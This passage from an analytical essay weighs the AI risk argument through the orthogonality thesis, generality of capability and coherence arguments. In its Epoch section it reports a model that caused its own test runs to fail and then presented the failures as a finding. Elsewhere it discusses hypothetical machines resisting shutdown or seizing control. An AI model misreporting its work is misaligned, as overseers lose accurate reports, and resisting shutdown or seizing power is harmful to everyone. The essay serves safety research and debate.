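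But the orthogonality thesis says only that a mind with any given goal could exist, so "sometimes" isn't enough to refute it. They would have to show that a sufficiently intelligent mind could not keep a bizarre goal. A participant in an online discussion of their paper pointed out that human goals already vary enormously. Andrew Wiles worked for years on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buddhists seek nirvana, and Hitler pursued genocide, and general intelligence didn't lead them to a common aim.

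### The soldier, the general and the Go program

Müller and Cannon's argument against using instrumental intelligence in both premises is more original. They start from the fact that superhuman game-playing programs such as AlphaZero threaten nobody, and ask what would have to change for one to become dangerous.

They take an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. After much self-improvement, the computer realizes that it would play better with more processors and a secure supply of electricity, and that it has to survive to play at all. It might study its opponents' psychology, or decide that the safest course is to kill everyone. By considering more than chess moves, it has stepped outside the "frame" of the game, meaning the set of things it treats as relevant to the problem.

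Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between frames as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing to attend to something more important.

They also compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier has orders, and looks for good ways to carry them out and stay alive. The general must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. Calling both "just problem solving" would hide the difference between doing well within one frame and choosing among many frames.

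Finally, they imagine a vastly improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. The risk argument requires some thoughts to be accessible to the program and others not. These are some of their examples:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | Winning by better play is more honorable than bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
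| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world could cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things are more important than winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon ask why the program, if it can work out that electricity, banks and human psychology are relevant to Go, would not also realize that reflecting on its goals is relevant. The line between the two columns seems arbitrary to them.

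Müller and Cannon treat "optimisation power" as a version of instrumental intelligence, in which a more intelligent system earns more reward in a larger set of environments. Using the term in every premise removes the ambiguity but doesn't answer the objection. Someone who argues this way still has to explain how a machine could have instrumental ability broad enough to threaten humanity without also being able to question its own goal.

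Müller and Cannon's own examples suggest an answer, which is that people change frames to serve a wider goal, and the ability to change frames does not determine what their widest goal will be. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, and reconsiders everything else in light of that aim. The adult who lets the child win has put another goal ahead of winning. A different adult might play to win, thinking the child needs to learn that the world is hard.

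### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article, supports this with the example of powerful aliens who offer people the equivalent of a million dollars for every paperclip. People could then apply everything they know to making paperclips.

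Häggström considers the four possible defenses of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that a superintelligent machine must be able to reflect on its goals, since people can. He also argues that it must act on whatever goals it has, because AI research defines a system's goal as what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal. His main claim is that reflection would rarely lead the machine to change that goal.

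Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal, however carefully it considers the alternative.

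The same reasoning can make a machine change its goal in unusual circumstances. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to value ecosystems. The kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer obeys, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The maximizer rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. So it can think about goals, and even give one up, through instrumental reasoning alone.

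Häggström then separates two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the Go program's list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence does not make every thought strongly accessible, since a more intelligent machine is *less* likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and killing all humans would leave the number of wins unchanged, then it is false that killing them has negative utility, and the program does not conclude that it does because it reasons well.

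He also considers giving such phrases a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal. "Killing all humans is bad" might mean that it breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it lowers the balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could work out that these claims are true and still have no reason to act on them, because its goal is to win at Go.

A participant in the online discussion made the same distinction with a thought experiment. You are in a simulation whose other inhabitants are not conscious, while all the real people are in secret prisons. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. You would happily bribe the person playing black to lose, and you would hardly care that winning by better play is more honorable. You would understand every thought on the list but act on few of those in the second column, because nothing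 in the simulation would matter as much as the game.

This example works because the player has an excellent moral reason to win, which the Go program lacks, but it still shows that someone can understand a moral consideration and not be moved by it in the circumstances. Müller and Cannon had anticipated such a repair, in which a machine has moral insight without moral motivation. They said that a defender would first have to show that this combination is possible, and that the orthogonality thesis would then no longer be needed. The demand is reasonable. The second point, if correct, helps their opponents, whose argument for risk would rely on one fewer disputed thesis.

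### What moral truth would have to do

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't drop its narrow goal of making paperclips and adopt a worthier one. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that a machine can have the kind of stable final goal that is under dispute.

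The answer has the same fault that critics find in "optimization power". If we call a machine a paperclip maximizer only while it maximizes paperclips, then by definition no paperclip maximizer ever changes its goal, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular machine will.

Häggström thinks the machine would reform if three contested philosophical views were all true:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
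2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (his version of moral cognitivism).
3. Any such agent that knows them must act on them (moral internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three views are necessary, because moral truths that a machine could discover and ignore would not protect anyone.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends part of this combination with an analogy. We can imagine a brilliant being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we should still expect a very intelligent AI to accept evolution, because it can reason generally. Similarly, a machine vastly smarter than any human might work out that some things aren't worth doing. The analogy is a good warning against treating what we can imagine as a guide to what will happen. But a machine that is wrong about evolution will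 make bad predictions, which gives it a reason to correct itself whatever its goals are. A machine that is "wrong" to want paperclips may predict everything correctly, so the analogy works only if worth is a fact that any good reasoner must discover and care about.

Even the full combination might not save humanity. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best, though they don't advocate this view and think it would undermine the idea of extinction as a "risk". Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine acting on this would turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise of keeping the Milky Way for people and using the rest of the accessible universe to produce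 pleasure.

Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but does not rule it out, so he treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true and would remove all danger if true, and the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 10%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Because this risk is above zero, he concludes that the risk argument still holds.

This rescues only a weak form of the argument, since a risk above zero could still be tiny. Häggström says he doesn't mean a tiny risk, and puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, for reasons he gives in a book. The orthogonality thesis can't support that estimate, which is Goertzel's point about the three-headed chicken, so the reasons in the book have to.

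### The AIXI-tl exchange

A commenter in the online discussion offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon that doesn't depend on any view about morality. The commenter argued that AIXI-tl would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. It is a version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers the same environments as Legg and Hutter's formula, with the same preference for simple ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl limits the length of the programs it considers and how long each may run. It is still far too demanding to build, since even a limit of 1,000 bits allows more than 10^301 possible programs, but its definition is simple enough for people to reason about how it would behave.

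Another participant replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't evidence that a system can do so without becoming unstable. A co-author of the paper added that it already made this point. The paper states that AIXI and similar systems can't revise the reward functions they optimize.

The reply is correct about AIXI, but it weakens Müller and Cannon's own argument. They had argued that a system able to step outside its frame should also be able to question its goal. AIXI has no narrow frame to step out of, since it searches through every kind of environment and would consider bribery as readily as a clever move if bribery led to more reward. It could also model people who argue about ethics, because they would be part of its environment. If it still can't revise its own goal, then a system can, at least in theory, have great breadth without being able to revise its goals.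 *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, similarly uses AIXI as one example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal.

AIXI is also an awkward example because its equations place the agent outside the world it models, so it might never conclude that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon list that thought among those a dangerous machine needs. A participant objected that a single counterexample refutes only a claim about all possible systems, while part of the paper's argument concerns what intelligent systems are usually like.

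So the risk argument need not equivocate. A defender can use "optimization power" in every premise, and being able to find means in many environments does not require a machine to revise its ends. Müller and Cannon are still right to ask why a real machine would keep its goal as its understanding widened. Häggström's answer works for a machine that judges every proposed change by one fixed final goal. AIXI has such a goal, and its enormous breadth, because its inventor wrote both into the equations. Engineers who train a neural network write neither into the network, so they have to examine the finished system to find out whether training has produced them.

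## Whether capability is general

Generality is the degree to which ability in some domains comes with ability in others, including unfamiliar ones. A machine might become brilliant at chemistry and stay hopeless at persuasion. The singular nouns "capability" and "optimization power" can obscure this possibility by suggesting a single quantity that engineers can increase to make a machine better at chemistry, persuasion and military planning all together. The premise about feasibility requires a machine that outdoes people at many different tasks, and if ability is less general, building one takes more separate advances.

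### The case against a single quantity

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and to improve the theory itself. Before long this person is better than anyone else at running businesses, winning elections and building armies, and can take over the world. Hanson expects readers to find this silly. "Better" describes whatever people want more of, and there is little reason to think that one theory could explain how to improve both jokes and armies.

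Hanson thinks "intelligence" has the same problem, because it stands for ability averaged over many mental tasks. He accepts that machines will eventually beat people at nearly all of those tasks, but he doubts that one small project could go from weak to unstoppable within weeks by discovering something the tasks have in common. Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" doesn't answer his objection, because Muehlhauser and Helm define optimization power as expected success across many goals. That is also an average, and an average can rise for many unrelated reasons.

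The development of language models since then supports Hanson only in part. Developers have improved their models at law, programming and biology in much the same way, with larger networks, more data and more computing power. That looks more like a general method of improvement than his comparison would suggest. But the method needs enormous amounts of hardware, which a small project doesn't have.

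In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has no single dimension. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also doubts that one machine could excel at every kind of thinking, because improving a design in one respect usually means giving something up in another.

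Squirrels' memory for acorns is a good argument against a single scale of capability, but it hasn't given them control of anything. One reply is that, to be dangerous, a machine would need to surpass people only in the abilities that bring control. Carlsmith's list is limited to tasks that bring power, such as persuasion and military strategy.

However, a machine may have most of the abilities a plan requires and be weak in one. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability. A machine that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the plan 77% of the time. If it succeeds at one of the steps only 20% of the time, that falls to 16%. The machine might pay a person or another AI system to do that step, but it would then depend on their help.

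### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knew and how much practice it had. If two people play chess equally well, but one practiced for a hundred hours and the other for ten thousand, the first is the more efficient learner. As Krakauer (2026) summarizes Chollet's objection in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, developers can make a system skilled by using enough training data, and that skill doesn't imply a general capacity for reasoning.

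In the argument for AI risk, a skill counts even if it took a lot of training data to learn. A machine that needed a million examples to learn how to break into computers is no less dangerous than one that needed ten. Efficient learning does matter for tasks with few examples, such as taking over the world, for which there are no successful cases to train on.

The latest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark measured the model at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness, meaning a set of tools for completing tasks, and at 63% with the standard one. Even 63% was well above the score of any other publicly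 released model. These scores count against the view that models can only repeat skills from their training. However, the 37-point gap shows how much the result depends on the tools, and a harness that suits these games may be of little use elsewhere.

Results from other games are mixed. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in the same publication that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. This rapid progress is from one model to the next, whereas Chollet's question is how quickly a single model improves with practice.

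People are the standard example of efficient and general learners. Yudkowsky's point that a person can learn to build both dams and hives is one version of an argument from the breadth of what people can learn. Our ancestors evolved as hunter-gatherers and gained nothing from understanding calculus or orbits, yet their descendants used much the same brains to reach the Moon. If evolution produced this breadth without aiming for it, engineers may be able to produce it too.

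Kelly would reply that human minds are not general-purpose either, only adapted to the problems of one species. The Moon landing also took hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had spent years learning one trade and could not have done each other's jobs. So the argument gives good reason to think that a single kind of brain can learn almost any trade, but less reason to expect one mind to be the best at all of them. A machine does have the advantage that its developers can copy whatever it learns.

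### Broad ability without a broad agent

The engineer Eric Drexler starts from this division of labor in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes what he calls comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler expects services to multiply until together they can do anything people want done, including developing new services. AI could therefore speed up its own progress without any machine rewriting itself.

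A hospital that wanted a new scanner, for example, might ask one system to propose designs, a second to criticize them and a third to simulate the best ones. Its staff would make the final choice. Each system could be superhuman at its task without having a goal beyond that task.

If Drexler is right, the premise about feasibility could be true of the whole collection of services but false of every system in it. The premise about control would then be hard to apply, because it assumes one powerful system that people are trying to restrain. But someone could connect the services and give the combined system a broad goal, and competition might encourage this if waiting for human approval at each step were slow.

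AI development since then has only partly fit Drexler's description. Developers sell one model for translation, programming and biology, rather than a separate system for each. But users mostly run separate copies of it on limited tasks, much as they would use services. Whether a very capable system would keep to such limits depends on how it pursues goals, and the breadth of its abilities alone does not determine that.

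### What test scores have in common

Psychologists have looked for a general ability in test scores for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. One common method, principal component analysis, works as follows:

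1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale every column so that all tests have the same average and the same spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that differs most between models. This is the first component.
4. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the columns. The result is the share that the first component explains.

The second component captures as much as possible of what remains. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r* (zero or higher), the calculation reduces to a simple formula:

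share explained by the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With five tests, the results look like this:

| Correlation between each pair of tests | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.71 | 77% |
| 1 | 100% |

On tests of people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in scores. It explains more for language models. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. The second explained 7% and separated arithmetic and programming from the harder mathematics and science.

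Studies with more models find a smaller but still dominant general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used 12 tests and, according to Krakauer, 591 language models. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had to try several statistical models because their original hypothesis gave no interpretable result and a single factor on its own fitted poorly. Their final statistical model adds a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

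*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the figure is almost 70%, but up to three components explain more variance than expected from random data. The paper uses all three to predict models' scores.

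These large numbers come from four separate analyses and count against the view that each ability develops on its own. But the tests are much alike. The neuropsychological study concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and Krakauer's five all have questions with definite answers. None of the tests measures whether a model can win over a hostile crowd or run a military campaign, so the factor provides little evidence about several of the abilities on Carlsmith's list.

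Krakauer thinks the general factor has passed its peak. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. The last group included the first models that reason at length before they answer, so the drop could mean that developers had begun to specialize. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Correlations also tend to fall when the best models all approach full marks, because the remaining differences are small.

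After removing the first component, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores are negative and that the ten average −0.24. He interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. The average is weak evidence for that, because when five tests have almost equal weight in the first component, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation close to −0.25. The positive correlations that remain between the two tests of harder reasoning (0.59) and between arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more informative.

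### Why scores could rise together without one ability

A shared factor describes a pattern in the scores, and that pattern could have several causes. Households with expensive cars also tend to have larger kitchens and better teeth because they have more money. A company with more computing power and data can likewise make a model that is better at everything its customers care about, even if no single general ability underlies the improvement.

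Time has a similar effect, because newer models are better at most things. Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. After he subtracted a straight-line trend from the scores, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, so the shared factor isn't just a result of comparing old models with new ones. But subtracting the trend doesn't correct for differences in size and cost, which can be large even between models released in the same month.

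Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at. If a company prepares its model for ten popular tests, the model will do better on all ten, whether or not it reasons any better. Ilić and Gignac conclude that the scores justify talk of general *achievement* but give little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

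The tests may also overlap in the small skills they require. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered this explanation of Spearman's result in 1916. If there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component explains about 60% of the variance, as much as on human tests, even though the example includes no general ability.

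The explanations lead to different predictions about the future, even though a machine that is good at everything is equally dangerous however it got that way. If scores rise together because companies spend more, progress will slow when spending does, and abilities for which there is little data may lag far behind. Chalmers's argument for an explosion requires a stronger link, in which raising one capacity raises others. A correlation caused by spending doesn't establish that link, because spending can raise each capacity separately.

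The percentages also don't show how high the scores are. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on judgment. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one component explains 100% of the variance, yet every model is far better at mathematics than at judgment. A model's abilities can therefore be extremely uneven even when there is a strong general factor. The premise about control depends on how each ability compares with people's, which the analyses don't measure.

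### Uneven results in 2026

Epoch AI condenses many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, and looks for the values that best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Under Epoch's formula, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But it assumes a single ability, so it would assign each model one number even if the model's abilities were unrelated.

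Separate versions of the index for different domains reveal what the single number leaves out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores for OpenAI's model and its main rival from Anthropic:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Which model is more capable depends on the domain. The gaps are small, and Epoch's figures change slightly over time. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166. But another benchmark shows the same weakness in a later model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Two separate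 benchmarks are unlikely to agree on this by chance, so the difference in what the companies' models are good at is probably lasting.

Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were close on the index, both averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could use, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

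*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six newer models Epoch tested in November also fell short of the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index. A model can therefore have the highest overall score and still not be good enough for a particular job.

One would expect the tie in October if the index and the work tasks measured a single ability, but with only 11 tasks it is weak evidence. If each task counts equally, a model that scored 60 points higher on three of them would raise its average by 16 points. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed one on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping these tasks keeps the test useful, but the remaining ones overstate how much of the work models still cannot do.

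In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that AI agents' success rates varied widely across its own researchers' tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help between August 1 and October 18 succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

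These two percentages alone don't show that the agents' ability is narrow, because writing serving code may simply be harder. A good student also scores higher on an easy exam than on a hard one. A fairer comparison would use tasks that take people equally long. OpenAI does group tasks by length, and success rose in both of the groups that EconoTimes reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
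|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One would expect this parallel rise if the agents were improving generally. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not show how much of the rise, if any, came from greater ability.

Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes the unevenness from a user's point of view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. From a single prompt, it worked out how to turn an obscure miniature keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. But when he asked for an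 engaging version of a famously hard literature course, the first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't detect the problem until he pointed it out.

Mollick's examples are one person's trials of one model, but like Hong and colleagues' work, they suggest that models struggle less with particular subjects than with taste and judgment in any subject. If this is a single weakness, fixing it could improve a model's work in many fields at once, which would be a striking case of generality. But it could also be many separate weaknesses. "Judgment" may be a word like Hanson's "betterness", covering abilities that have nothing in common, such as judging a poem and judging an experiment.

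### How to test for generality

An experiment could separate general ability from the effects of scale and shared data. Researchers would take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics alone, and train the other an equal amount on text without mathematics. They would then test both on negotiation, laboratory planning and other tasks that neither was trained on. If the copy with extra mathematics did better on all of these tasks, abilities would be linked in the way Chalmers's argument requires. If it improved only at mathematics, the correlations between benchmarks would more likely come from spending and data.

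As a second test, Epoch could use the index to predict how models will rank on new kinds of work before anyone tests them on that work. Frequently correct predictions would be evidence for a single ability, while repeated misses would count against it, especially if the same model kept doing worse than predicted in the same domain.

The premise about feasibility could be true even if both tests clearly failed. A company could train one model separately in every domain that matters, making it as broad as any machine the risk argument describes. That would probably take longer, and developers would know which abilities they were adding, because each would need its own data. If abilities transfer strongly, however, a company that only wants a model to program better may also make it better at persuading people or hiding its mistakes. The company would then have to test for abilities it never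 meant to teach.

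## Whether capable systems pursue goals coherently

A machine that surpassed every human at chemistry, persuasion and programming might still pursue no goal with those abilities, or pursue one goal today and the opposite tomorrow. People who speak of optimization power already assume that a system has a consistent purpose, but those who speak of capability need a separate premise for this, such as Carlsmith's agentic planning. The risk argument often uses a stronger version of that premise, in which capable systems act coherently, meaning that everything they do fits one stable set of goals.

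### The money pump

The best-known reason to expect coherence is that incoherent preferences make an agent waste resources. Suppose an AI agent that books travel prefers Paris to Oslo, Rome to Paris, and Oslo to Rome, each strongly enough to pay €1 for the swap. It starts with a ticket to Oslo and €100, and meets a trader who has tickets to all three cities.

| Step | Ticket | Money left |
|---|---|---|
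| Start | Oslo | €100 |
| Swaps Oslo for Paris | Paris | €99 |
| Swaps Paris for Rome | Rome | €98 |
| Swaps Rome for Oslo | Oslo | €97 |

The agent preferred the new ticket in every trade, yet it now holds its original ticket and has €3 less. If the trader keeps going, the agent will have €1 left after 33 rounds. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have been better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

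Many writers on AI risk generalize from such cases. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So those systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.

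The writers usually add that such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that people can exploit existing language models with money pumps and with Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. It describes these failures as "amenable to intervention", so developers may be able to train them away. The argument is a forecast about more advanced systems, so today's failures don't refute it. But they do show that a model can be useful enough to sell and still have circular preferences.

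### What the theorems leave out

Thornley rejects the first step, because none of the theorems that people cite for it actually establishes it. The most famous is the one by von Neumann and Morgenstern. It states that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
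- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

None of this concerns waste or exploitation, so the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also needs money-pump arguments to conclude that inconsistent agents waste resources. Other theorems on Thornley's list have similar limits. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

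The travel agent's preferences violate transitivity. Thornley concentrates on completeness, because the most careful money pumps for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people still couldn't choose, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

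An agent with such a gap could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this loss with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. Thornley proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer.

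One critic replied that a trader could always swap the two goods in whichever direction the money pump required, since an agent with no preference between them would not object. An agent following Thornley's policy would object, though it would need to remember which options it had refused.

So no theorem shows that competent agents must maximize expected utility. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since an agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still rank both far above being switched off, and may pursue either one relentlessly. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* admits to having sometimes been careless about such distinctions, but still expects any AI system powerful enough to end the current period of acute danger "to not pass up on free valuables". People can make this prediction about very capable systems without relying on a theorem.

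### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to a later step in the argument. He argued that knowing a machine maximizes expected utility doesn't tell us whether it pursues goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of twitches the creature makes and 0 to every other sequence. The creature maximizes this function perfectly, and we could write a similar function for a rock.

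*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Two twitching robots illustrate the connection. One has motors wired to a random number generator, and the other plans how to twitch as often as possible over the next century. Both maximize some utility function, but only the planner's is about how the future turns out, so only the planner has a reason to guard its power supply and stop people from switching it off.

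The coherence argument therefore needs the premise that the machine's preferences are about outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) includes this premise in its setup. Each action leads to a definite next state, and the values concern the state of the world at some final time. The theorem doesn't cover the twitching creature, because it "values" the sequence of its own movements.

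Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training supplies the premise. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system on results, and a system that goes around in circles gets worse results, so training selects against doing so. Natural selection did the same to animals, most of which behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on how companies train AI systems. The reason to expect coherence is only as strong as the tendency of that training to reward long-term results over, say, following instructions or staying within limits.

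In an online discussion of Shah's objection, one participant argued that a market can be full of easy profits if its traders don't care about money. The example was a pretend stock market played by high school students, many of whom care only about making prices match their favorite funny numbers. Another participant replied that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the traders who did care to set prices. Selection might work this way without anyone intending it. Which participant is right about AI depends on whether incoherent systems face anything like bankruptcy. A company may well keep using a system that is bad at pursuing goals of its own, as long as it does its job.

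### Pushing toward a goal without maximizing

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even if training makes AI systems care about results, the risk argument needs more than that. A utility maximizer takes every effective opportunity to get what it values, so many different goals would lead it to seek control of everything. But a system can reliably produce a result in ordinary circumstances without looking for new ways to produce it. Grace calls systems that push toward goals without maximizing utility "pseudo-agents". Every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system has.

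Thermostats are near one end of Grace's range. A better thermostat might also open the windows, and one near the other end might build a mining empire to fund research into keeping the room at 68 degrees. Grace also imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house well without ever thinking about improving itself, because none of its reflexes lead to that thought.

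Customers might prefer machines in the middle of this range. If a maximizer tends to do terrible things when its goal is slightly wrong, it will also tend to do annoying things for the same reason. Employers already prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but perhaps not a very high degree of it.

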